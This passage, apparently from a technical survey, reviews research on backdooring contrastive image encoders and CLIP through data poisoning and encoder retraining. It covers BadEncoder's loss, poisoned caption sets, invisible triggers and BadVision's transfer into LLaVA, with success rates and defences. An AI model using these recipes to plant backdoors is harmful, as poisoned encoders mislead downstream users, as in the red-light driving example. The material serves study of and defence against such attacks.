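In a supervised backdoor, a more conspicuous trigger generally works better, because the false label tells the classifier what to do with it. CTRL's success depends on a balance. Li and colleagues proved that, under common assumptions about contrastive encoders, the average similarity between triggered images and images of the target class is at least

α − ε / (2(1 − α))

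where ε is a small number. With ε at 0.1, this lower bound is 0.04 when the trigger's share α is 0.1, about 0.55 when it is 0.78 and back to 0.40 when it is 0.9. A weak trigger has too little influence, while an overpowering one drowns out the very features that would tie it to the target class.

Experiments show the same rise and fall. The researchers examined each triggered image's 100 nearest neighbours in the embedding space. As they strengthened the trigger, the share of neighbours from the target class rose to 100% and then dropped to zero. The attack success rate followed a similar curve, with some delay.

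*On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2023), by several of the same researchers, compared supervised and contrastive backdoors. It found that the success of contrastive attacks also depends on the size of the patch. On CIFAR-10 images, which are 32 pixels wide, attacks on SimCLR had a success rate of 57.0% with a patch 5 pixels wide, but 0.1% with one 10 pixels wide. Attacks on BYOL and MoCo did best with the 10-pixel patch, at about 65%, and fell below 1% with one 20 pixels wide. Supervised attacks stayed near 100% as the patch grew.

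They attribute the difference to what each kind of training learns from a poisoned image. A supervised classifier can learn the trigger from the poisoned images and the real objects from the clean ones, so the two groups have the same label but occupy different regions of the embedding space. A contrastive encoder has to learn both the trigger and the object from the same poisoned images, because the object connects these images to the target class and the trigger connects them to one another. As a result, the embeddings of poisoned and clean images of that class become entangled. For a MoCo encoder trained on CIFAR-100, about 31% of the nearest neighbours of a clean target-class image were poisoned images, and about the same share came from the target class itself.

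This entanglement undermines defences that look for a separate group of poisoned examples. One such defence, Anti-Backdoor Learning, flags training examples whose loss drops unusually fast. In supervised training, the loss on poisoned images often falls to near zero within a few passes through the data, but in contrastive training it falls at about the same pace as on clean images. When Li and colleagues used the defence to set aside 1% of the training set, it caught 92.8% of the poisoned images in supervised training and 2.4% in contrastive training.

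Although triggered images are entangled with clean ones, the researchers also noticed that they form a much denser cluster than any class of clean images. They used this to filter the training data, removing the densest clusters and training a new encoder on the rest. With 1% of the CIFAR-10 images poisoned, one setting of the filter removed 96.6% of the poisoned images and 10.2% of the clean ones, and the attack success rate after retraining was 13.3%. A more cautious setting removed only 0.4% of the clean images but missed a fifth of the poisoned ones, or about a hundred of the 50,000 training images, and the attack still succeeded 43.8% of the time.

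### Noisy Alignment

Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025) present the most successful of these attacks on ImageNet-100 in *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*. They argue that data poisoning does so much worse than encoder retraining, where the attacker controls the loss, because earlier poisoning attacks connect the trigger to the target class but do nothing about the rest of the triggered picture. If someone puts the trigger patch on a photograph of a panda, the panda's features can outweigh the patch.

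The geometry is simple. Split the embedding of a triggered image into a part of length a that points towards the target and a part of length b at right angles to it. The cosine similarity to the target is then

cos = a / √(a² + b²)

If a is 0.6 and b is 0.8, the similarity is 0.6. Reducing b to 0.2 without changing a raises the similarity to 0.95. An attacker therefore gains as much from making the encoder ignore the panda as from strengthening the patch. BadEncoder's loss does both because it directly rewards similarity between triggered images and the target.

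Noisy Alignment imitates this with poisoned images alone. The attacker adds a trigger patch to an unrelated photograph, puts it next to a photograph of the target class, and saves the two as one image. When one crop falls in each half, the encoder has to match, for example, a panda with a patch to a dog. Across many such images, the unrelated content changes while the patch stays the same, so the encoder learns to rely on the patch and disregard the rest. The method uses the same kind of crop calculation as CorruptEncoder, and the best layout has the two photographs touching.

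Chen and colleagues compared it with the earlier attacks on ImageNet-100, using about 650 poisoned images for each attack. The table gives attack success rates for classifiers built on the finished encoders.

| Attack | MoCo v2 | BYOL | SimSiam | SimCLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch on the target class (Saha and colleagues) | 50.9% | 70.2% | 51.2% | 33.9% |
| CTRL | 1.1% | 4.7% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| CorruptEncoder+ | 55.1% | 20.4% | 26.1% | 42.1% |
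| Noisy Alignment | 84.8% | 71.4% | 97.1% | 64.8% |

BadEncoder, which retrains the encoder, scored between 94% and 98%. Noisy Alignment beat it with SimSiam, by 97.1% to 94.2%, but fell well short with the other three methods. To test the diagnosis, the researchers also ran a version in which the attacker could feed chosen pairs directly into training. This version used the ordinary contrastive loss and reached at least 96% with all four methods. The remaining gap therefore seems to come from crops that fall in the wrong places, not from the lack of a special loss.

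To gain this advantage, Noisy Alignment used as many pictures of the target class as there were poisoned images, whereas CorruptEncoder started from three. On the smaller images of CIFAR-10, Noisy Alignment reached 73% to 86%, outperforming BadEncoder with three of the four training methods.

Another attack, BLTO, succeeded about 99% of the time on CIFAR-10, but the backdoor accounted for only 9 to 18 percentage points of that. BLTO trains a network to generate its triggers, and they resemble the target class so closely that they succeeded 80% to 90% of the time even with an unpoisoned encoder.

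Chen and colleagues also trained a supervised classifier on Saha and colleagues' poisoned images, with their correct labels. The trigger worked on 24.8% of ImageNet-100 images, less often than with any of the four contrastive encoders, but on 80.9% of CIFAR-10 images, more often than with any of them. Training without labels therefore doesn't consistently protect against this kind of poisoning.

### The same attack, with very different results

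Published success rates for the same attack can differ by a factor of ten. The table compares results on ImageNet-100. All of them use MoCo v2 except CTRL's own figures, which come from three other training methods at twice the poisoning rate.

| Attack | Original paper | Zhang and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch on the target class | 9% | 5.5% | 50.9% |
| CTRL | 20% to 39% | 28.8% | 1.1% |
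| CorruptEncoder | 96.2% | 96.2% (same paper) | 55.1% (improved version) |

The likely explanation for CTRL is that Li and colleagues did not blur images during training. Many contrastive methods do, and blurring removes fine ripples. When Chen and colleagues switched off the blur on CIFAR-10, CTRL's success rate with SimCLR rose from 22.0% to 81.1%.

CorruptEncoder's lower score may be due to when it was measured. Chen and colleagues found that the attack's score reached 60% to 80% within the first 50 to 100 passes through the data, then often declined. They suspect that later training weakens the association between trigger and target because it spreads embeddings more evenly. They report the score at the end of training, which is also what a user of the finished encoder would get, rather than the peak score.

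The differences between the patch attack's results are harder to explain. Chen and colleagues trained for longer than Saha and colleagues and got more accurate classifiers, at about 68% against 50%. But Zhang and colleagues, whose classifiers were just as accurate as Chen's, measured the lowest success rate. Zhang and colleagues also used a different patch and took the poisoned images from another source. The choice of target class could account for part of the gap, since results varied a lot between classes in the original experiment. No experiment has separated these factors, so 9% and 51% are both fair measures of what the attack can do.

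Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking*, re-tested six poisoning attacks in a common set-up. The success of Saha and colleagues' attack depended heavily on image resolution, and that of CTRL on both the dataset and the training method. The success of CorruptEncoder and PoisonedEncoder depended on the downstream task, so the attacker has to know in advance what the encoder will be used for. BLTO and Noisy Alignment were the most reliable across datasets and training methods.

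Triggered images clustered densely whatever they originally showed, even where the success rate was low. Dai and colleagues propose using this as a watermark. The owner of an image collection adds a few triggered pictures before releasing it. If a company's encoder later groups triggered images unusually tightly, the owner has statistical evidence that the company trained on the collection. The watermark can work even if the backdoor is too weak for an attacker, because the trigger doesn't need to lead to any particular class.

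### Removing the backdoor by distillation

Saha and colleagues also proposed a defence that doesn't require finding the poisoned images. The user trains a new encoder, the student, to imitate the suspect one, the teacher, on a smaller set of clean images. For each image, the method computes how similar the teacher's embedding is to those of a random set of other images, and trains the student to reproduce those similarities. The clean images don't contain the trigger, so the student has no opportunity to copy the teacher's response to it.

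They tried this on MoCo v2 encoders with 1% poisoning, the strongest version of their attack.

| Encoder | Clean images used, as a share of the training set | Accuracy on ordinary images | False positives with the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned teacher | – | 50.1% | 1,683 |
| Student | 25% | 44.6% | 38 |
| Student | 10% | 38.3% | 45 |
| Student | 5% | 32.1% | 54 |

The best student made 35 false positives on images without the patch, so the patch itself had almost no effect any more. Distillation lowered accuracy by 5.5 points, and by much more with fewer clean images. It also works on the later attacks. Zhang and colleagues used it with 20% clean data to reduce CorruptEncoder's success rate to 1.0%, which lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. Chen and colleagues used it to reduce Noisy Alignment's success rate to below 1%, also with a loss of accuracy.

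An organisation that scrapes the web because it can't inspect its images would have difficulty finding the large, trusted set of clean images it needs. It might first want to check whether the encoder has a backdoor, but on ImageNet-100, Feng and colleagues' detector failed to detect either the patch attack or Noisy Alignment.

Changing the crops is the other option, but it also has a serious drawback, because contrastive learning relies on the same random cropping that the attacks exploit. When Chen and colleagues made every crop cover at least 80% of the image, Noisy Alignment's success rate fell from 82.3% to 0.5%, but accuracy fell from 66.1% to 42.9%.

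### Larger and newer encoders

Nearly all of this evidence comes from small networks trained on 50,000 to 130,000 images, while current general-purpose encoders such as Meta's DINOv2 learn from far larger collections. DINOv2 trains partly by matching different crops of one picture, so poisoning could plausibly affect it, but none of these experiments measures how many poisoned images an attacker would need. Dai and colleagues mention DINOv2 as a landmark model, but their 2026 tests use SimCLR, MoCo, BYOL and SimSiam.

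Recent work uses DINOv2 mainly to defend against backdoors. In *The Platonic Defense*, Chen and colleagues compare a suspect encoder's embeddings with those of DINOv2, which they treat as a trusted reference. This comparison depends on DINOv2 itself being clean.

*Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026) extends this kind of attack to models that learn an encoder and sort images into groups at the same time, so no classifier has to be trained with labels afterwards. The attacker can still alter only a small part of the unlabelled data, but has full knowledge of the model's architecture and training objective, which Saha and colleagues' attacker did not need.

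## How does retraining tie a trigger to one image, in image-only encoders and in CLIP?

A data poisoner has to rely on training to link the trigger to the target. An attacker who can change an encoder's weights can instead write a loss that specifies the desired embeddings and train the encoder until it produces them. BadEncoder (Jia and colleagues) can do this with a single photograph of the target class, both in encoders trained only on images (image-on-image) and in CLIP's image encoder (image-on-pair). Chen and colleagues still consider this kind of attacker in *The Platonic Defense* (June 2026), where the attacker controls the pre-training and then releases a backdoored encoder.

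### The three terms of BadEncoder's loss

The attacker starts with a clean encoder f and changes a copy of it, f′. The attack also needs a set of unlabelled images x, a trigger and a reference image r, for example a photograph of a truck. With one reference image, the copy is trained to minimise

loss = L₀ + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂

L₀ = −avg cos(f′(x + trigger), f′(r))

L₁ = −cos(f′(r), f(r))

L₂ = −avg cos(f′(x), f(x))

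where λ₁ and λ₂ set the weights of the second and third terms. Both are 1 in the main experiments. L₀ pulls every image with the trigger towards the reference image. L₁ keeps the reference image where the clean encoder put it, and L₂ does the same for ordinary images.

The two encoders are identical when retraining starts, so L₂ is already at its minimum of −1 and L₁ is close to it. If triggered images start with an average similarity of 0.3 to the reference, the total loss is about −2.3. The lowest possible total is −3, so nearly all the improvement must come from lowering L₀. The other two terms penalise changes that lower L₀ by disturbing the rest of the encoder.

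L₁ is needed because both embeddings in L₀ can move. Without it, training could reduce L₀ by moving the truck photograph's embedding towards those of the triggered images, and a classifier might then no longer recognise the photograph as a truck. Struppek and colleagues avoided this problem in their attack on text encoders by using the fixed clean encoder to embed the target.

Jia and colleagues tested each term by leaving it out. They used an encoder trained on CIFAR-10 and a downstream classifier for STL-10, with "truck" as the target class. With a clean encoder, the classifier was 76.14% accurate and labelled 10.38% of triggered images as trucks.

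| Loss | Accuracy on ordinary images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| All three terms | 76.18% | 99.73% |
| Without L₀ | 76.48% | 9.48% |
| Without L₁ | 75.85% | 59.15% |
| Without L₂ | 50.08% | 9.09% |

Without L₀, nothing connects the trigger to the truck, and the success rate is about what it would be without a backdoor. The last row shows that removing L₂ also lowers the success rate, which is more surprising because L₂ is only meant to preserve ordinary accuracy. Jia and colleagues explain that the damaged encoder makes the classifier mislabel the reference image, so the triggered images get the wrong label too. An attacker therefore can't raise the success rate by sacrificing accuracy, since the backdoor depends on an encoder that still works. The success rate also starts to fall once λ₂, the weight on L₂, exceeds about 1, whereas λ₁ can be as high as 10.

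The unlabelled images show many different things, and the only feature they share in L₀ is the trigger. The encoder can therefore reduce L₀ by responding to the trigger and ignoring everything else. Huang and colleagues found that in backdoored encoders, an active trigger drew almost all of the network's attention and the rest of the picture contributed very little to the embedding. In an example from Feng and colleagues, triggered images had an average similarity of 0.99 to one another in a backdoored encoder, compared with 0.29 in a clean one.

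### Results on encoders trained on images alone

Jia and colleagues trained SimCLR encoders on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, added backdoors and built downstream classifiers for other datasets, including GTSRB, which has images of German traffic signs in 43 classes. The trigger was a white square 10 pixels wide, which covers about a tenth of a 32×32 image. Each row of the table describes a separate backdoored encoder.

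| Encoder trained on | Classifier for | Target | Accuracy, clean encoder | Accuracy, backdoored encoder | Success without backdoor | Success with backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | Priority sign | 81.84% | 82.27% | 2.79% | 98.64% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Digit one | 58.50% | 69.32% | 37.53% | 99.14% |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | Truck | 76.14% | 76.18% | 10.38% | 99.73% |
| STL-10 | GTSRB | Priority sign | 76.12% | 76.63% | 1.67% | 95.04% |
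| STL-10 | SVHN | Digit one | 55.35% | 65.59% | 46.11% | 97.64% |
| STL-10 | CIFAR-10 | Airplane | 86.77% | 86.55% | 12.30% | 98.51% |

The backdoored encoder's accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the clean encoder's except on SVHN, where it was more than ten points higher. Jia and colleagues suspect that the additional training gave it better features for SVHN's cluttered images. A user who compared the two encoders on ordinary images would have no reason to suspect the backdoored one, and might prefer it for its accuracy on SVHN.

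The attack doesn't need the encoder's original training data. Jia and colleagues replaced the unlabelled CIFAR-10 images with 10,000 photographs of food, and the success rate was still 98.15% for STL-10, 93.27% for traffic signs and 84.80% for house numbers. When they used images from the original training set, about 20% of them were enough for a high success rate. This matters for an outsider who republishes somebody else's encoder and may not have access to its training set.

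The minimum trigger size depends on both the encoder and the downstream task. With the CIFAR-10 encoder, the square had to be at least 3 pixels wide for house numbers, 5 for STL-10 and 10 for traffic signs. With the STL-10 encoder, 3 pixels were enough for traffic signs.

One encoder can also hold several backdoors. Jia and colleagues used white, green and purple squares in different positions to target three STL-10 classes at once, and each trigger succeeded at least 99.7% of the time. When they aimed the three triggers at three different datasets, the success rates were 93.35% for traffic signs and 100% for the other two.

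They then attacked an encoder that Google had trained on ImageNet and released. They used 1% of the ImageNet training images, about 13,000, and a white square 50 pixels wide on images 224 pixels wide. The success rate was at least 98.9% on traffic signs, STL-10 and house numbers, and accuracy on all three was slightly higher than with the clean encoder. The attack is therefore unlikely to work only on small encoders trained in the researchers' own laboratory.

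### The classifier has to recognise the reference image

These high success rates depend on the reference image. Jia and colleagues repeated the STL-10 attack with three truck photographs from the internet.

| Reference image | Accuracy on ordinary images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| First truck | 76.18% | 99.73% |
| Second truck | 76.10% | 11.64% |
| Third truck | 75.63% | 0.23% |
| All three | 75.33% | 99.24% |

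The downstream classifier recognised the first truck but misclassified the other two. The third result is far below the 10.38% a clean encoder gives, so the trigger probably still had a strong effect. It apparently moved images towards the third photograph as intended, but the classifier labelled that region as something other than truck. A low success rate can therefore mean that the backdoor works but leads to a class the attacker didn't intend. This would still be a serious fault for users, because images with the trigger would be misclassified.

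The attacker doesn't control the downstream classifier and can't be certain which photographs it will recognise, so using several reference images reduces the risk of failure. If the reference embeddings stay fixed, the average similarity in L₀ is highest in the direction of their sum, so the triggered images gather at a point between the three trucks. Jia and colleagues conclude that the attack works as long as the classifier recognises at least one reference image. Their evidence is one set of three photographs, and the geometry doesn't guarantee the result, because two badly placed references could pull that point into another class.

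In the truck experiment, the trigger doesn't always lead to the attacker's class. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots and other physical systems, therefore makes too strong a claim when it states that a single compromised encoder spreads its backdoor to all downstream tasks.

### Why an image can be the target in CLIP

CLIP's zero-shot classifier compares images with captions, yet BadEncoder uses a photograph as its target and leaves the text encoder unchanged. This works because the clean image encoder already maps the truck photograph closer to "a photo of a truck" than to the other class captions. L₁ keeps the photograph there, and L₀ moves the triggered images toward it. If they get close enough, their nearest caption will also be "a photo of a truck".

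The bound given earlier for a linear probe also shows how close is close enough, with caption embeddings in place of the probe's weights. Let u be the embedding of a triggered image and r that of the reference image, both scaled to length one, with cosine similarity c. Their distance is d = √(2 − 2c), because |u − r|² = |u|² + |r|² − 2u·r. Now let t be the embedding of the truck caption and s that of a rival caption, such as "a photo of a ship", also scaled to length one. The reference image favours the truck caption by a margin of

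m = r·t − r·s

Replacing r with u changes this margin by (u − r)·(t − s), which can't be larger than the product of the two lengths, d · |t − s|. The triggered image is therefore certain to get the truck caption if

d · |t − s| < m

for every rival caption.

For example, suppose the reference image has a similarity of 0.30 to the truck caption and 0.22 to the ship caption, the next most similar, so the margin is 0.08. The two captions share most of their words, so suppose their similarity to each other is 0.8, which puts them √(2 − 1.6), or about 0.63, apart. If the triggered image has a similarity of 0.995 to the reference, d is 0.10 and the margin can shrink by at most 0.063. That leaves at least 0.017, so the classifier must choose "truck" over "ship". If the similarity is 0.99, d is 0.14 and the margin could shrink by 0.089, so the guarantee no longer holds.

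An attack can succeed at similarities well below the level that guarantees success, because the margin shrinks by the full 0.089 only if the triggered image is displaced from the reference exactly in the direction from the truck caption to the ship caption. In a space of 512 dimensions, a random displacement of the same size would typically change the margin by only about 0.004. Real displacements aren't random, since any remaining trace of the ship probably pulls the image towards the ship caption, but they would rarely shrink the margin by the full amount.

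This argument doesn't require the image to be close to its caption in absolute terms, and in CLIP it usually isn't. *Modest-Align* (2025) measured an average image-caption similarity of 30.48 on COCO, a set of captioned photographs. That figure is the cosine divided by a temperature, so with CLIP's usual temperature of 0.01 it corresponds to a cosine of about 0.30 and a distance of 1.18. *Mind the Gap* (2022) found that CLIP's image and text embeddings lie in completely separate regions of the shared space, and *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) shows the same separation in two versions of CLIP and in FLAVA, another pair-trained model.

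Zero-shot classification works despite this gap because only the ranking of the captions matters. BadEncoder can therefore keep the embeddings of triggered images within the image region and move them to that of a photograph that already produces the caption ranking the attacker wants.

### Results on CLIP

Jia and colleagues didn't have CLIP's training data, so they used CIFAR-10 images as the unlabelled set. They tested the backdoored image encoder with trained downstream classifiers and with zero-shot classification.

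| Classifier | Task | Target | Accuracy, clean encoder | Accuracy, backdoored encoder | Success without backdoor | Success with backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | GTSRB | Priority sign | 82.36% | 82.14% | 5.37% | 99.33% |
| Trained | STL-10 | Truck | 97.09% | 96.69% | 10.00% | 99.81% |
| Trained | SVHN | Digit one | 70.60% | 70.27% | 20.79% | 99.99% |
| Zero-shot | GTSRB | Stop sign | 29.83% | 29.84% | 1.96% | 99.82% |
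| Zero-shot | STL-10 | Truck | 94.60% | 92.80% | 10.08% | 99.96% |
| Zero-shot | SVHN | Digit zero | 11.73% | 11.16% | 53.55% | 100.00% |

The clearest zero-shot result is on STL-10. The clean classifier was good at the task and labelled only about a tenth of triggered images as trucks, while the backdoored one labelled nearly all of them as trucks. The attack also lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 1.8 percentage points, which means a third more errors. With a trained classifier, accuracy fell by only 0.4 points, likely because a trained classifier can adjust to small changes in the embeddings, while the caption embeddings in zero-shot classification stay fixed.

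The zero-shot result for SVHN proves little, even though its 100% success rate is the highest in the table. An accuracy of 11.73% is barely better than guessing among ten digits, so the classifier was of no practical use, and the clean version already labelled more than half of the triggered images "zero". The traffic-sign classifier was also weak, with an accuracy of about 30%, but guessing among 43 signs would give only about 2%. Its success rate rose from about 2% in the clean version to 99.82%, which is good evidence of a backdoor.

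Feng and colleagues later made 36 image-on-pair encoders from a version of CLIP, 12 for each of three target images. This confirms that others can reproduce the attack, but it doesn't show how often the attack fails, because the team discarded the less successful encoders.

These tasks have between 10 and 43 classes. If a classifier had a thousand captions, more of them would score close to the top one, so the margins would generally be smaller. Triggered images might then have to be closer to the reference image to get the same label, but these experiments don't test that.

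### Triggers that people cannot see

BadEncoder's white square is easy to notice. Researchers had already developed much subtler triggers for supervised classifiers, such as slight warping or a colour filter, but these work badly in encoders trained without labels. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning*, put four existing subtle triggers into BadEncoder in place of the square. Their average success rates over six combinations of encoder and downstream task were between 11% and 29%, but individual results sometimes varied widely. CTRL's ripple, for example, had a success rate of 98% on traffic signs with one encoder and 8% with another.

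The researchers argue that these triggers are too similar to the changes that contrastive training teaches an encoder to ignore. SimCLR, for example, distorts colours during training, so a trigger that slightly changes the colours may have little effect on the embedding. They prove this for an ideal case in which an encoder gives all altered versions of an image the same embedding. If the trigger is one of those alterations, adding it does not change the embedding.

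The proof shows that an encoder can't have both this perfect invariance and the backdoor. It doesn't rule out retraining that gives up some of the invariance to make room for a backdoor, so the experiments matter more than the theorem. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that a SimCLR encoder did poorly at distinguishing warped images from ones with ordinary training alterations, as their explanation predicts.

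The INACTIVE attack assumes the same control over retraining as BadEncoder, and the attacker must also know which image alterations the original training used. A second network learns to add a trigger to each image while the encoder learns to respond to it. The trigger must differ from those alterations without visibly changing the picture.

INACTIVE's success rate averaged 99.09% over the same six combinations, and its accuracy on ordinary images averaged 73.10%, compared with 72.96% for clean encoders. When the researchers stopped requiring the trigger to differ from the usual alterations, success rates for an encoder trained on STL-10 fell from 98–100% to 52–68%. Overlap with those alterations therefore matters, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the attack still worked more than half the time.

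A structural similarity score, on which 1 means that two images are identical, was used to measure how well the trigger is hidden. Images with INACTIVE's trigger averaged 0.96 against their originals, while images with BadEncoder's patch averaged 0.84. By another measure, meant to reflect human perception, CTRL's ripple was harder to see than INACTIVE's trigger.

These results qualify Feng and colleagues' conclusion that an encoder needs a distinct feature such as a patch. INACTIVE shows that a faint trigger across the whole image can be distinct enough if the attacker designs it for the encoder. *GhostEncoder* (2023) had already combined BadEncoder-style retraining with invisible triggers that differ for each image.

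On CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, INACTIVE reached a 100% attack success rate, higher than CTRL, which only poisons data. INACTIVE's attacker also controls the training, so the comparison can't show which trigger is better.

There is less evidence for CLIP. INACTIVE had a success rate of 99.95% with a trained classifier, and accuracy fell from 70.6% to 68.98%. The task was apparently SVHN, since the clean accuracy and the BadEncoder results given for comparison match those Jia and colleagues report for that dataset. The test didn't include zero-shot classification, so it doesn't show whether an invisible trigger can also make CLIP match an image to the target's caption.

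### Encoders inside vision-language models

Many developers of vision-language models leave the image encoder unchanged while training the rest, so a backdoor in the encoder can pass into the finished system. Liu and Zhang (2025) tested this in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* with an attack called BadVision. They retrained a large CLIP encoder used in LLaVA-1.5 and the EVA encoder used in MiniGPT-4.

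The attacker wants the language model to describe one target image, such as a cat lying on a rug, whatever the real picture shows. This is harder than fooling a classifier. A classifier might use an embedding of 512 numbers and only has to choose a class, whereas these language models receive tens of thousands of numbers that also describe colours, backgrounds and the positions of objects.

In BadVision, the attacker first leaves the encoder unchanged and searches for a faint noise pattern that moves any image's embedding towards the target embedding. The pattern changes each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255. The attacker then retrains the encoder to move these embeddings the rest of the way while keeping those of ordinary images in place. The target embedding comes from the fixed clean encoder, so the loss needs no separate term like BadEncoder's L₁, but it has another term that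 makes the backdoor harder to detect. Liu and Zhang used 5,000 unlabelled photographs and assumed that the attacker knows nothing about the vision-language model that will use the encoder.

A caption counted as a success if it mentioned the main subject of the target image. The table gives the results on COCO photographs. "Noise alone" is a faint noise pattern used on the clean encoder. BadEncoder's patch has the same total strength as BadVision's noise.

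| Encoder | Attack | Similarity of triggered images to target | Similarity of ordinary images to their clean embeddings | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Noise alone | 0.548 | – | 21% |
| CLIP | BadEncoder | 0.588 | 0.550 | 2% |
| CLIP | BadVision | 0.850 | 0.952 | 100% |
| EVA | Noise alone | 0.542 | – | 3% |
| EVA | BadEncoder | 0.722 | 0.878 | 99% |
| EVA | BadVision | 0.759 | 0.881 | 99% |

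BadEncoder's 2% success rate on CLIP isn't directly comparable with the rates above 99% that Jia and colleagues report. The two experiments used different versions of CLIP, different triggers and different outputs of the encoder, and writing a caption is harder to control than choosing among ten classes. In the experiment with the 2% rate, BadEncoder also badly damaged the encoder. Its embeddings of ordinary images had a similarity of only 0.55 to the clean encoder's, and LLaVA performed poorly even without the trigger. Liu and Zhang suggest that CLIP, which is smaller than EVA, lacked the capacity to learn the backdoor and keep its normal function. The result shows that BadEncoder doesn't automatically transfer to encoders used with LLaVA, but it doesn't establish that CLIP resists such attacks.

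With BadVision's trigger, LLaVA had an average relative error of 77.6% across eight tests of captioning, question answering and object recognition. Without the trigger, its scores fell by an average of only 1.4 points. In two of the tests, LLaVA still answered almost 35% of questions correctly with the trigger present. But many of the questions in those tests were yes-or-no, and it got 54% of these right, which is close to guessing. It answered 14.73% of the open-ended questions correctly.

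Because the encoder changes what the language model receives, the false answers can stay consistent through a conversation. In one example, a picture shows vehicles waiting at a red light, and the user asks whether they can keep driving at the same speed. The clean model answers no and mentions the light, while the backdoored model answers yes and describes a car on a tree-lined road.

The backdoor also carried over from the smaller version of LLaVA-1.5 to one with almost twice as many parameters, with no further training and no loss of success. For comparison, Liu and Zhang ran an attack that alters the language model instead of the encoder. That attack had to be repeated for the larger version, where its success rate was 65.7%, compared with 86.3% on the smaller one. Retraining the backdoored CLIP encoder on 30,000 clean images reduced BadVision's average success rate only to 94.17%.

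Liu and Zhang also tried two attacks that poison image-caption pairs, including the one by Carlini and Terzis, and measured how close triggered images came to a chosen target image. The largest increase in average similarity was from 0.232 to 0.265. These attacks are designed to move images closer to captions, so the small increase doesn't mean they failed. An image can move closer to captions about cats without moving closer to any particular photograph of a cat. The result supports Feng and colleagues' decision to separate image-on-pair from text-on-pair attacks, even though both target the same encoder.

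## How do a few hundred false captions backdoor an encoder trained on image-text pairs?

In BadEncoder, the attacker writes a loss that ties the trigger to the target. An attacker who only contributes training data can't change the loss, but CLIP's loss already pulls each image's embedding towards its caption's, so anyone who supplies captions can influence how the encoder embeds the images. Carlini and Terzis's text-on-pair attack relies on this. They say they adapted existing methods and needed no new technical ideas.

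### Building the poisoned pairs

The attacker chooses a class that a downstream classifier might have, such as "basketball", and a trigger, which in these experiments was a checkerboard patch 16 pixels wide. The attacker then finds captions in the training data that contain the word "basketball", stamps the patch on assorted images and gives each image one of those captions. The resulting poison set is

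P = { (xᵢ + trigger, c) }

where the xᵢ are varied images and each c is one of the captions found. One pair might be a photograph of a cat with the patch in a corner and the caption "basketball point guard attempts a dunk against sports team".

The word search also returns captions that mention basketball but describe something else, such as a hoop without a net outside a rural house. Carlini and Terzis found that the attack still works because most of the captions fit the class. The attacker doesn't need to know how users will later word their class descriptions for zero-shot classification.

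A poisoned pair can have an unusually strong effect on training. When CLIP matches an image to the captions in a batch, its loss is −log p, where p is the fraction that works like the probability of choosing the right caption. If s is the similarity between the image and its own caption, then

∂loss/∂s = −(1 − p)/τ

so the pull between the two is proportional to 1 − p. An ordinary pair that the encoder already matches with p = 0.9 has a pull of 0.1/τ. In a batch of 1,024 pairs, nothing about the cat favours the basketball caption, so p might be about 0.001 and the pull almost 1/τ, ten times as strong. The pull weakens only when the encoder finds some way to match the pair. It could memorise each poisoned picture separately, but the patch is a single feature that works for all of them. Learning to respond to the patch also has little effect on the loss for clean images, because they don't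 contain it.

### Why the captions have to vary

Carlini and Terzis vary the captions so that training changes the image encoder rather than the text encoder. With 300 different captions, the text encoder would have to change 300 embeddings, while the image encoder only has to learn one patch. Taking the captions from the training data probably helps too, because each caption also appears with its real image, which holds the caption's embedding in place.

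The poisoned captions still share the class name, and the text encoder could learn to embed that word differently. Accurate captions containing the same word make this less likely. If the word is "basketball", 300 poisoned captions are a small minority beside 3,000 accurate ones, but they outnumber 30 accurate ones ten to one, and the word's embedding may then drift towards those of the patched images.

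Yao and colleagues found that in a collection of a million image-text pairs, more than half of the ImageNet classes had too few captions to supply even 30 poisoned texts.

### What 300 pairs achieved

Carlini and Terzis trained CLIP-style models from scratch on the 3 million pairs of Conceptual Captions, with a ResNet-50 image encoder. They always placed the patch in the upper left corner, in both training and testing. They trained 32 models at each of three poisoning rates because results vary between training runs. The highest rate was 0.05%. They report the lowest as 0.0005%, but their plotted results start at 150 pairs, which is 0.005%.

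When 0.01% of the training pairs, or 300 pairs, were poisoned, the attack succeeded about 50% of the time in zero-shot classification, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among the 1,000 ImageNet classes. None of the poisoned models was significantly less accurate on ordinary images.

With 1,024 pairs per batch, one pass through the data took about 2,930 batches. Only about one batch in ten contained a poisoned pair, and those batches usually contained just one. The encoder therefore doesn't need to compare patched images with one another to learn what they have in common. Over 30 passes, it processed poisoned pairs 9,000 times and clean pairs about 90 million times.

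The backdoor may also form early in training. Yao and colleagues found that after two or three passes through the data, an image of the target class ranked first for more than 40% of queries containing a text trigger.

### Changing the answer for a single image

Targeted poisoning uses the same method with one picture. The attacker pairs an unaltered image x′ with several captions about the wrong class:

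P = { (x′, c) }

| | Targeted poisoning | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Images in the poisoned pairs | One image, repeated | Many images, all with the patch |
| Poisoned pairs, out of 3 million | 3 | 300 |
| Share of the training data | 0.0001% | 0.01% |
| Zero-shot success | 40% | About 50% |
| Inputs affected | One image, chosen before training | Any image with the patch |

The 40% success rate is the chance that a poisoned model assigns the chosen image to the attacker's class, while the 50% rate is the share of patched test images assigned to that class.

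Targeted poisoning needs so few pairs because the model only has to memorise one picture. Carlini and Terzis note that contrastive models fit their training examples much more closely than unseen ones, with a gap that is large even compared with that of supervised classifiers. Memorising does not help with a backdoor, because the trigger has to outweigh whatever else a new picture shows.

In later experiments by Yao and colleagues, the success of targeted poisoning stopped rising at about 35 captions per image. The figure of three pairs is a useful warning of how easily an attacker can change one answer, but it is little help in estimating what a backdoor requires.

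### The backdoor z-score

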